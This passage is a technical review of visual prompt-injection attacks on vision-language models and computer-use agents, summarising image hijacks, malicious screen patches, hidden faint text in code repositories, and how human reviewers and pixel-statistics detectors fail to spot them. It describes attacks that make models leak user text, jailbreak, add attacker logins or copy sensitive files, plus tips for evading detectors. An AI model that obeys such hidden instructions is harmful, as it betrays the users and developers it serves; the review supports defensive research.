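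A wrong answer also has greater consequences when the model is part of an agent, where software turns its output into actions such as opening a program or sending an email. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a whole computer. Such an agent takes a screenshot, a parser marks the buttons and text on it, a vision-language model writes the next commands, and the computer executes them. The attacker doesn't need to send the agent anything, because a picture in a social media post, an advertisement or a desktop background reaches the model through the screenshot.

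### Faint patterns and faint text

Attackers can hide an instruction in an image in two different ways. One is an optimised perturbation, which works like an adversarial example and contains no text. A person who enlarged the image and raised its contrast might see noise but couldn't read a message.

Hidden text is a written instruction in small type, distorted letters, or a shade close to the background. Anyone who finds it can read it, and in principle so can software that extracts text from images. Some images show their text only after a system shrinks them, so detecting it involves image processing as well as reading.

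Optimised images are the closer relatives of adversarial programs. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, define their attack as a single image x̂ for which

M(x̂, c) ≈ B(c)

for every text c in some large set. M is the unchanged model and B is the behaviour that the attacker wants. An adversarial program is one pattern that works with many pictures, while a hijack is one picture that works with many texts.

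How closely the image resembles an adversarial program depends on B. If the attacker wants the same message whatever the user types, the image installs no new task and is more like the universal perturbations that cause a classifier to make errors. An image that gives every answer a political slant does install a task, in roughly the sense of the 2018 experiments, because the output has to depend on the question. Hidden text is less like an adversarial program because it relies on the model's normal ability to read and follow instructions.

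The two attacks also differ in who submits the images. In reprogramming, the attacker submits them and collects the answers, whereas in most visual prompt injection, the victim or the victim's software submits the image. This may happen only once, so the operator may never see a suspicious run of queries.

### Image hijacks

Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They had white-box access and tried to produce four behaviours:

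- a fixed message that sends the user to a malicious website;
- a command that would email the user's text to the attacker;
- a jailbreak, meaning that the model complies with harmful requests that its safety training should make it refuse;
- a false belief, namely that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome.

The researchers tested the images on texts they had not used to make them. For the fixed message, they counted a trial as a success only if the model reproduced the message exactly.

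| Largest change per pixel value | Fixed message | Emailed text | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |

The fixed message never worked at 2/255 but nearly always worked at 4/255, the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The false belief needed much larger changes to the image, reaching 70% at 64/255 and 85% with no limit. Its test had only 20 questions, so the 5% at 8/255 is a single answer.

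These differences fit the distinction between a fixed output and an installed task. The email attack has to copy whatever the user wrote, and it did worse than the fixed message at every budget where either worked. The gap was wider when the attacker controlled only a square patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the image. There, the fixed message succeeded 95% of the time and the email attack 4%. The false belief had to change the answers to some questions and leave others unchanged. Bailey and colleagues used a different training method for that behaviour, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the accuracy that adversarial programs lose when an attacker hides them.

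The experiment used a model from 2023 and provides little evidence about the robustness of present systems. It mainly showed that a barely visible change to one picture could control a model's output for almost any request.

### Self-interpreting images

Zhang and colleagues aimed for answers that still fit the picture and the question but are slanted the way the attacker wants. A user would soon become suspicious of a model that answered every question with an advertisement for a strange website. In one of their examples, a user asks about a chart of a share price, and the hidden instruction determines whether the model interprets it optimistically or pessimistically.

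They tried twelve such instructions on three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with white-box access and a budget of 32/255. They used 15 photographs with 100 questions each and kept 60 of the questions for testing. For comparison, they gave the models the same instructions in plain text.

Success varied widely. MiniGPT-4 answered in Spanish 80% of the time with the altered images, compared with 79% when the text asked for Spanish. All three models inserted an advertisement for a cryptocurrency scheme in 33% to 51% of answers, and an attacker's link in 22% to 31%. A hidden instruction to be negative barely affected LLaVA, whose answers were negative 5% of the time with it and 3% without it, and InstructBLIP's answers became less negative, falling from 26% to 18%. Another language model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, so the answers alone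 would have given users little reason to suspect anything.

In several cases the altered image worked better than a written request. LLaVA answered in Spanish only 1% of the time when asked to in writing, but did so for 21% of questions about the altered images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's later training had suppressed abilities that the underlying language model still had, and that the images restored them. If so, the perturbation selected among the network's existing abilities, much as a program in Englert and Lazić's proof selects which units to use.

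These images are less well hidden than Bailey and colleagues' best ones. The perturbation budget of 32/255 is eight times the ImageNet convention. On a common measure of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, the altered images scored about 0.35 against their originals, close to the average for pictures that the researchers had blurred, flipped, compressed or otherwise transformed. Halving the budget to 16/255 lowered the rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%. The paper gives the rate for unaltered images as 18% in one table and 8% in another, so the remaining effect is either 8 or 18 percentage points.

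### Malicious image patches against computer-use agents

Aichberger and colleagues applied the attack to agents that operate a Windows computer. They used a public test environment, the Windows Agent Arena, and open models from the Llama 3.2 Vision series. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of the desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. They limited each pixel to a small change so as not to disturb the parser. The hidden instruction was a complete short program in the agent's command format. One version exhausted the computer's resources, and another opened a pornographic website.

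A patch that the researchers made for one user request and one screenshot always worked in that situation. It often worked for other requests too, but it always failed on a different screen. They then made patches for 12 requests and 12 screens at once, and tested them on requests and screens not used to make them. These patches succeeded in 100% of tests when the model always chose its most likely next token, and in 75% to 90% with ordinary random sampling.

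The effect of random sampling follows from how the researchers decided that a patch was finished. They stopped when the model gave every token of the malicious program a probability above 99%. A model that always takes the likeliest token then reproduces the program without fail. A model that samples may go wrong at any token, and the guaranteed chance of getting through is only

0.99³³ ≈ 72%

for the 33-token program, and 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% for the 52-token one. Actual rates were higher because most probabilities exceeded the minimum. A longer hidden program needs higher certainty at each step, which is one reason to expect that elaborate instructions are harder to hide than short ones.

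The patches also still worked after some changes to the agent. With a parser they had not been made for, their success rate was 40% to 98% without random sampling and 24% to 71% with it. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the site, the patches worked on 42% and 67% of unseen screens without random sampling.

The test conditions somewhat favored the attacker. The post with the patch was always first in the feed, and no desktop icon covered the background patch. The researchers also inserted the patches directly into the screenshots, so the results don't reflect any compression that a social media site applies to uploads. They point out that a hijacked agent could repost the picture and spread the attack to others, but left that to future work.

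### Attacks from 2026

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacks only the vision encoder. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models tested, so the attack takes much less computation than one on the whole model. It changes what the model takes the picture to show, for instance an ambulance instead of a tank, and contains no instruction.

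With white-box access to the encoder, the researchers tested 1,000 random pairs of photographs on each model, changing pixel values by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels. The altered image made the model describe the attacker's chosen picture in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the limit to 51 levels didn't help against Phi-3.5-Vision. Making the description wrong in any way was much easier, and succeeded in 93% to nearly 100% of cases.

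Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, tried to change how the model understands the user's question by altering only the image. They targeted the middle layers of the network, which combine information from the image and the text. At 16/255, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time on the models used to make the images. Its success rate on six other open models was 66%, averaged over those models and three datasets.

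The attacker in these tests knows the user's exact question, which Bailey's and Aichberger's attackers do not. Each dataset also had only one target (a sheep, a cat or a phone). A model that answers "sheep" may have switched to the attacker's question, as Yang and colleagues argue, or it may have mistaken the picture for one of a sheep. Some of the rival methods they tested are designed to cause that mistake, and one of them reached success rates of 89% and 95% on BLIP-2 in two of the datasets. High success rates are therefore not strong evidence that the image changed the task.

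In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) put the attack in the text, as an adversarial suffix of odd-looking words that the attacker prepares once and attaches to a prompt template. When a user copies the template and adds a picture, the model gives the attacker's preset answer, whatever the picture shows. To make the suffix work across images, they alternated between finding pictures on which it failed and improving it on those pictures. They report success rates more than 30% above earlier methods on MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, mainly with white-box access. Like an adversarial program, the suffix is one fixed addition to many inputs. But nothing is hidden in the user's image, so an operator who screens only images would miss the attack.

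### When written text works better

All the optimised attacks above need long computations on a model's weights. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) compared them with a much simpler method, writing the instruction in the picture in a slightly different shade. Llava-Next-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, had to name the breed of a cat or dog from four choices, and the hidden text told it to give a particular wrong answer.

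Making the perturbations on such a large model would have taken a lot of compute, so Zhu made them on a related 7-billion-parameter model and transferred them to the large one. The table shows how often the large model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 500 pictures, for the best variant of each method.

| Largest change per pixel value | Faint text | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
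| 16/255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Without any attack, the model was right 91% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong choices, it would have given the attacker's answer about 3% of the time by chance, so the transferred perturbations achieved very little at 8/255. The comparison shows that an attacker without the target's weights, or without the computers to use them, may do better with faint text. It does not show that text beats a perturbation made on the target's own weights. Bailey and colleagues had 94% success with that kind of perturbation at only 4/255, although on a smaller model and a different task.

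This advantage depends on the model. In a preliminary test with clearly visible text, Zhu found that models with 3 to 32 billion parameters could report what the text said but did not do what it asked. Llava-Next-72B and Qwen-VL-Max followed a simple instruction, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also followed a harder one, to describe a tiger as if it were a cat. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that an attack that writes instructions in the picture succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average across six models, most of them small and several years old.

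Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported that faint text failed to steer MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP because those models could not reliably read words in images, even black text on a white background. Developers have since improved models' reading and instruction-following for other reasons, and these improvements have removed the obstacle.

Yang and colleagues' results also show that structural similarity to the original image can be a misleading measure of concealment. The written instruction scored about 0.98 to 0.99, far higher than any optimised perturbation in the comparison, although the researchers describe it as directly visible to users. Such scores average over the whole picture, and a line of text changes only a small part of it.

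### How far the attacks reach closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so an attacker has to optimise an image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

In the largest test of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models and found no single image that broadly jailbroke models it had not been made on. They had some success between models that started from identical weights and differed only in having more training or more data. Even that failed when one model had gone through one stage of vision-language training and the other through two. They concluded that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model matters a great deal, and noted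 that attacks transfer more easily between ordinary image classifiers and between text-only models.

Other experiments on optimised instructions mostly agree. Bailey and colleagues' fixed message never worked when they moved it from LLaVA to BLIP-2 or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. They then made one image for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch for three Llama 3.2 Vision models. It succeeded at least 92% of the time on each but failed on the fourth model in the series. Both groups found that their images made the attacker's output slightly more likely even on the new model, and took this as a sign that better methods might succeed.

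Much of Yang and colleagues' 66% average comes from older models, so it is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems. The average also uses whichever source model worked best for each target, and they report that transfer is stronger between similar architectures. On Qwen2.5-VL, success was between 13% and 29%. On one dataset, images from the closely related Qwen2-VL succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL 21% of the time, compared with 9% to 11% for images from the three other source models.

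Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. A universal jailbreak has to work for many requests and overcome the model's safety training, and a malicious patch has to make the model reproduce dozens of tokens exactly. Yang's images only had to produce one expected answer to one known question. Bailey and colleagues distinguish between hiding instructions in an image and changing what the image appears to show. They cite two 2023 studies in which attacks of the second kind transferred to models whose weights the attacker could not see, including Google's Bard. A plausible reading of these results is that an attack transfers less well the more precisely it has to control the output, though no single experiment has varied that alone.

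In Zhu's test, attacks rarely transferred even between systems that share a vision encoder. The large and small LLaVA models use the same encoder, but perturbations that targeted it produced the chosen answer at most 12.6% of the time, possibly because the two systems cut up and resize images differently. This result counts against Zini and colleagues' argument that an image made against an open encoder would work on any system that uses it. For a closed model, the attacker usually knows neither the encoder nor how images are resized.

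Zhang and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 to make images with hidden instructions, which had clear effects on several open models. They also tested the images on GPT-4o, a closed model. There, an instruction to be positive lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and an instruction to be negative raised the share of negative answers only from 5% to 6%. An instruction to be neutral had a larger effect, raising the share of neutral answers from 67% to 83%. These figures overstate how well a typical image works, because the researchers picked the most successful of ten versions of each image. They conclude that the attack can work when the attacker doesn't know the victim's model. That holds for the open models they tried, but the GPT-4o results give it little support.

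The 2025 and 2026 experiments by Aichberger, Yang, Zini and their colleagues used only open models, so they can't show that optimised instructions now work on the leading commercial systems. GPT-4o is too old for results on it to show whether its successors are vulnerable. The danger to products built on open models is better established. An attacker can download the weights, prepare an image that works on several models, and distribute it widely. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

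### DeepKeep's InkJect claims

Text in images doesn't have to transfer in this way, because any model that reads and follows instructions is a possible target. In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells security products for AI systems, announced such an attack, called InkJect. According to IT-Online, a trade news site, the company found that the attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

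In DeepKeep's scenario, an attacker places an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks a coding assistant to build something from that repository, the assistant reads the image along with the other files. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page, and the assistant also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use. The instructions were in near-invisible text, such as white on white. DeepKeep says that slanting or distorting the letters kept software that scans images for text from detecting them, while the models could still read them. It also says that the same models would have flagged and refused the instructions if they had received them as ordinary text.

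The account is plausible because Zhu had already shown that GPT-4 and GPT-4o follow visible instructions in a picture, and Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of prompt injection against Claude's computer-use feature. But DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the finding, and IT-Online doesn't report success rates, the number of attempts, or any comment from OpenAI or Anthropic, to which DeepKeep had disclosed the problem. Success that "varied across models" could mean 90% on one and 2% on another. The claim that InkJect is a new class of vulnerability is also doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues refer to examples from October 2023 of instructions written in an imperceptible shade.

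Ferra.ru's short Russian news item *Исследователи спрятали вредоносные инструкции для ИИ в обычной картинке* ("Researchers hid malicious instructions for AI in an ordinary picture") describes a very similar attack on coding assistants. The hidden instruction took effect only when the developer later asked for an unrelated feature. The assistant could then copy sensitive project files into what looked like normal code. The item doesn't name the researchers, so it can't count as independent confirmation of DeepKeep's work.

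It does report that the outcome depended less on the model than on the tool around it. Some assistants carried out the hidden instructions, while others detected a problem and refused. If that is right, a success rate for "GPT-5.2" or "Claude Opus 4.5" would mean little without knowing which product ran the model and what actions that product allowed.

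## What human reviewers can see

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because it keeps within a small budget, or because they can't see it themselves. Elsayed and colleagues described some of their 2018 programs as nearly imperceptible without testing them on viewers. The word can refer to a person's failure at any of three tasks:

- telling an altered image from the original when the two are side by side;
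- spotting an altered image with no original to compare it with;
- recognising what the alteration makes a model do.

Someone who reviews uploads faces the second and third tasks, because the sender keeps the original. Many experiments test only the first.

### Why success at comparison says little about review

Signal-detection theory is a standard way of analysing how people judge whether an image has been altered. It assumes that an image gives the viewer an impression of some strength, and that the viewer says "altered" when that strength exceeds a threshold. Suppose the impression is graininess, and an alteration adds 3 units of it. The viewer's readings of the same image vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Ordinary photographs also differ in graininess, with a standard deviation of 5 units, because cameras, lighting and compression differ.

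When the two versions are side by side, they share the same photograph, so its own graininess cancels out. The viewer has to see a difference of 3 against an error of √2, and picks the right image

Φ(3/√2) ≈ 98%

of the time, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

With a single image, the viewer can't separate the added grain from the photograph's own. The alteration is still 3 units, but the spread is now √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. The viewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the first number divided by the second, about 0.59. If the reviewer may flag no more than 5% of harmless images, the share of altered images that they catch is

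1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.59) ≈ 15%

The same person looking at the same alteration therefore succeeds 98% of the time at the first task and 15% at the second. These numbers are invented, but the gap will be large whenever photographs differ from each other much more than the alteration changes them. The third task, telling what an alteration does to a model, is harder still. If one perturbation makes a model insert advertisements, another does nothing, and both add 3 units of grain, a viewer can't tell which is which.

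### Why a pixel budget is only a proxy

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change people detect at some fixed rate, such as 75% of the time when choosing between two images. It varies from picture to picture, partly because busy texture makes a faint pattern of similar fineness harder to see, an effect vision scientists call visual masking.

Suppose a perturbation randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 8 levels. In a patch of clear sky where pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 levels, the standard deviation rises to √(2² + 8²), or about 8.2, roughly four times the original. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 30 levels, it rises to about 31, an increase of 3.5%. The perturbation's L∞ size is 8 in both cases. Brightness may also affect how visible a change is. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) informally observed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool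 both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that small changes can look larger in dark regions.

Other ways of adding up pixel changes have the same weakness. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several with people's judgements of just-noticeable differences. The general formula for a p-norm is

(|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For changes of +3, −4 and 0, the 3-norm is the cube root of 27 + 64, or about 4.5, between the L2 size of 5 and the L∞ size of 4. The 3-norm came closest to what people saw but left a lot of variation unexplained. Structural similarity and distances between a neural network's internal representations did not match people's judgements either.

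Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small pixel difference between two images, as measured by an Lp-norm, is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. It isn't necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes almost every pixel value but hardly changes how it looks. In their two examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture changed, some by at least 87% of the full range.

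Evidence that a small norm isn't sufficient comes from three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 small pictures. Some saw originals, some saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and others saw pictures altered to fool people as well. The table shows how often each group's labels were right.

| Size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
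|---|---|---|---|
| L0: on average 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits in the last column by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. The L0 result is decisive because two edits of about the same size had opposite effects on viewers. The limits in the other two rows are generous, with an L2 of 6 being twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and an L∞ of 0.1 about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

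The researchers also acknowledge that they measured how people labelled the images, not whether people noticed the alterations. A person can see speckles all over a picture of a frog and still call it a frog. The 97% in the table therefore doesn't show that the altered digits looked untouched.

### Perceptual distance measures

Researchers have tried to replace pixel norms with measures closer to human vision. Structural similarity is an older measure of this kind, and Sharif and colleagues give examples of how it can mislead. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89 out of 1, and two portraits with different faces scored 0.95. When one picture from each pair was compared with a copy that had uniform noise added, the scores were lower, 0.77 and 0.87, even though the subject was the same. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly shifted or rotated copy.

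LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images inside a trained neural network. Its distance is

d(x, x′) = sum over layers l of the average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l(x) − a_l(x′))‖²

Here a_l(x) is the network's rescaled activity at layer l when it processes image x, and w_l is a set of weights fitted to human judgements. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), researchers collected those judgements by showing people a reference image with two distorted versions and asking which was more similar to the reference.

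*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and found that LPIPS distance correlated well with how easily people perceived the changes. This may still be compatible with the finding that distances inside a network don't match just-noticeable differences, because LPIPS uses weights fitted to human choices. A measure can also rank attacks by visibility without showing when a change to a particular photograph becomes noticeable.

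LPIPS is useful to researchers who compare attacks, but a reviewer can't compute it for an upload without the original. It can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* used barely visible perturbations to reverse a measure's ranking of which of two distorted images was closer to the reference. An attacker could therefore make an image score well on such a measure without making it look better to people.

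### Asking people to find altered images

Side-by-side tests give very different results for different attacks. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared original images with versions that contained an adversarial patch. For each pair, they could answer that the left image looked adversarial, the right one did, both did, or neither did. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for an existing method and in 4.2% for a new one designed to be invisible. The second figure is well below the 25% expected from random answers, probably because participants chose "neither" when in doubt. They might have shown some ability to tell the images apart if the test had required them to pick one.

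*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) showed 598 online workers each pair of original and altered images for three seconds and made them choose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed its colours and 43.3% when it had changed its texture. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. These attacks aren't limited to small pixel changes, so a large change can pass if it looks natural.

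The experiment closest to a reviewer's second task is in Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They asked 330 people to judge whether each of 50 bird photographs, shown one at a time, had been altered. Participants caught more than 80% of the images altered by 8/255 and a majority of those altered by 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. This suggests that people who are looking for alterations can see them fairly often at 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

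Three features of the study made the task easier than real review. Participants first saw examples of altered images. Each photograph appeared in five versions, one of them the original, so participants could compare each version with those they had seen earlier. Four of every five images were altered, so a person who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection for M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. They also mistook more clean images for altered ones at the smaller budget, which suggests that many of their answers at 8 levels were guesses.

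At about the same budget, people found more than 80% of the altered images in one study and 27.4% in the other. The studies used different attacks, different photographs and different shares of altered images, and that share affects how readily people answer "altered". The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

A second test in the 2026 study compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. Participants were told that exactly half of 40 images were altered and had to select the 20 most altered, though all 40 were. They selected 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, 54% of those made by SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those made by M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. This is good evidence that attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in visibility. But because participants had to select half the images, the percentages had to average 50% across the four attacks, however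 visible the changes were. The 30% shows that M-Attack's images looked less altered than the others, not that 70% of them would get past a reviewer.

A test that matched a reviewer's work would show each image alone, leave out the originals, make altered images rare, and report false positives along with detections. None of these four studies does all of that. Cost is not much of an obstacle. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing imperceptibility with human raters, puts the price of a full study at about £215. It also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a substitute for the raters. The model rated single images from −2 to +2, at a cost of about $4.90 for 2,966 images. Such ratings need to be checked against human ratings, since a perturbation might affect the model doing the rating.

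### Influence without notice

Some well-known experiments show that adversarial perturbations can influence what people see, but these results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether people can detect the perturbations. A perturbation can bias a person's choice, and a person can notice a perturbation, but either can happen without the other.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns to cut short further visual processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". In most conditions, the perturbations could change pixel values by up to 32 levels, a limit deliberately large enough to make them noticeable. The researchers made the perturbations with ten networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring at the edges of human vision.

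In one condition, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. A picture of an aeroplane, for instance, might carry a perturbation with a budget of 40 levels that pushed networks towards "dog". People chose the label that the perturbation favoured more than half of the time in all three groups of images (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). When the right label was available, the perturbations caused extra mistakes. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image weakened the effect, so the loss of image quality cannot be the whole explanation.

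*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on perturbed images than on images with the flipped pattern. The effect size (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the results) was 0.66. The team overlaps with the earlier one and the numbers of participants match exactly, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same data, not a replication. With no time limit, 50 other people made errors on 13.5% of perturbed images of cats and dogs and 8.9% of those with the flipped pattern. The researchers concede that the perturbation may cause some of the effect by covering up useful details.

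Three further experiments, each with about 390 participants, tested smaller perturbation budgets, from 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. Participants saw two slightly different versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2 levels, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. Cohen's d for people, which compares the average bias with the variation between participants, was 0.18 to 0.20 across the three experiments.

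In the main task of these experiments, the researchers never asked participants whether anyone had tampered with an image. They also found no credible evidence that conspicuous perturbations, as measured by structural similarity, biased people more than inconspicuous ones. The 52% therefore doesn't measure whether a reviewer would notice a change of 2 levels. Redgrave and Czajka asked people to spot such changes, and people usually couldn't.

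### Guessing what an alteration does

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out how a network had labelled an adversarial image, which is closer to the reviewer's third task. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants and no time limit. The first used 48 abstract patterns to which AlexNet had given labels such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Given the network's label and a random alternative, participants chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

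People also beat chance on more realistic attacks. With handwritten digits that had some pixels changed, 89% of participants picked the network's wrong answer more often than chance. With photographs that had a patch of noise in one corner, 87% did. These percentages are shares of participants, not how often they picked the network's answer.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the broader conclusion. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely from person to person and from image to image. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for factors such as which images and alternative labels people saw. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour.

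Even on the more favourable reading, the results give reviewers little help with hidden programs. Zhou and Firestone mostly used images with clearly visible patterns, and they doubt that people could decipher faint changes spread over a whole photograph. Their participants also knew that a machine had labelled each image and had a set of possible answers. A reviewer has neither that knowledge nor a set of answers, and even a reviewer who guessed the network's label wouldn't know what it stands for in the attacker's task.

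### Rare targets

Attacks are probably a small share of what most reviewers see, and people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in laboratory searches, including simulated baggage screening. One explanation is that people who seldom find a target start to require stronger evidence before they report one.

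Signal-detection theory shows how large this shift could be. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of d′ = 2, much better than in the earlier example, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If a share p of the images is altered, the best threshold is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

standard deviations above the average harmless image. The results for four values of p are:

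| Share of images altered | Altered images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 38% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The top row has the same share of altered images as Redgrave and Czajka's study. A reviewer who caught 95% of altered images at that share would catch only about 10% if one image in a hundred were altered, even with the same eyesight and skill. Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, and they may shift theirs less than this. An operator can also tell reviewers that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which lowers their threshold but adds to their workload.

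### Magnification and contrast enhancement

Magnification could make faint changes easier to see, though the experiments above did not set out to test it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note that the eye resolves fine detail only in about the central five degrees of vision, and the images in their experiment were 14.2 degrees wide. A reviewer who enlarges a picture and moves across it can examine every part in detail, but this takes longer than a glance.

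Contrast enhancement exaggerates the differences between pixel values, but it can't distinguish a perturbation from the photograph's own grain. In the earlier example, multiplying all contrast by k gives a sensitivity of

d′ = 3k / √((5k)² + 1²)

The reviewer's d′ is 0.59 without enhancement, and enhancement cannot raise it above 0.6, because the limit is the variety of ordinary photographs, not the reviewer's eyesight. Enhancement helps more with smooth images. If their own graininess had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 5, a tenfold enhancement would raise d′ from 2.7 to 5.9. An attacker who can choose the cover image therefore has a reason to avoid clear skies and plain walls.

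Enhancement also does little to explain a perturbation once it is visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a tiny perturbation makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. People can't recognise any meaningful structure in that perturbation even when it is magnified. Research papers often print magnified perturbations, but researchers can isolate them by subtracting the original photograph, which a reviewer can't do.

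Contrast enhancement works much better on hidden text. Suppose an attacker writes an instruction in a shade 3 levels darker than the white background. Software that stretches the range from 245 to 255 over the full scale increases that difference to about 76 levels, enough for a reviewer to read the text.

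## Detectors that judge one image at a time

Faint perturbations are hard for people to spot because ordinary photographs differ from each other more than the perturbation changes them. Software faces the same variety, but it can measure things people can't see, such as the model's internal activity. A detector may score an image using its pixels, that activity, or how much the model's answer changes after a slight change to the image.

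Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on adversarial examples that force errors. None of the detector experiments below included an adversarial program, so their results are only indirect evidence about hidden programs.

### Statistics of the pixels

Steganography is hiding messages in innocent-looking files, and steganalysis is searching for them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using methods from steganalysis and from multimedia forensics, the study of whether someone has tampered with a picture or recording. Researchers in both fields had always assumed an opponent who knows the possible detection methods and tries to evade them.

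A typical method predicts each pixel from its neighbours and measures the errors. Suppose four neighbouring values in a patch of sky are 100, 101, 102 and 103. Each of the two middle values is the average of the values beside it, so the errors are zero. If a perturbation changes them by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the four values become 108, 93, 110 and 95, and the errors for the middle two become −16 and +16. The method then counts how often each size of error occurs across the image, and a classifier trained on clean and altered images learns which counts suggest tampering.

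Busy texture such as grass hides the perturbation from the detector, as it does from human viewers, because errors of 16 are common there. Even in the sky, raising all four values by 8 would go undetected, because the errors would stay at zero. An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore choose a smoother pattern, though it may affect the model less.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) reports accurate detection of several kinds of attack. It also claims that attackers can't directly apply the usual adaptive attack, because the detector isn't a neural network and has no gradient to follow. This protection is weak because an attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error, or train a neural network to imitate the detector and attack that instead.

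### The model's internal activity

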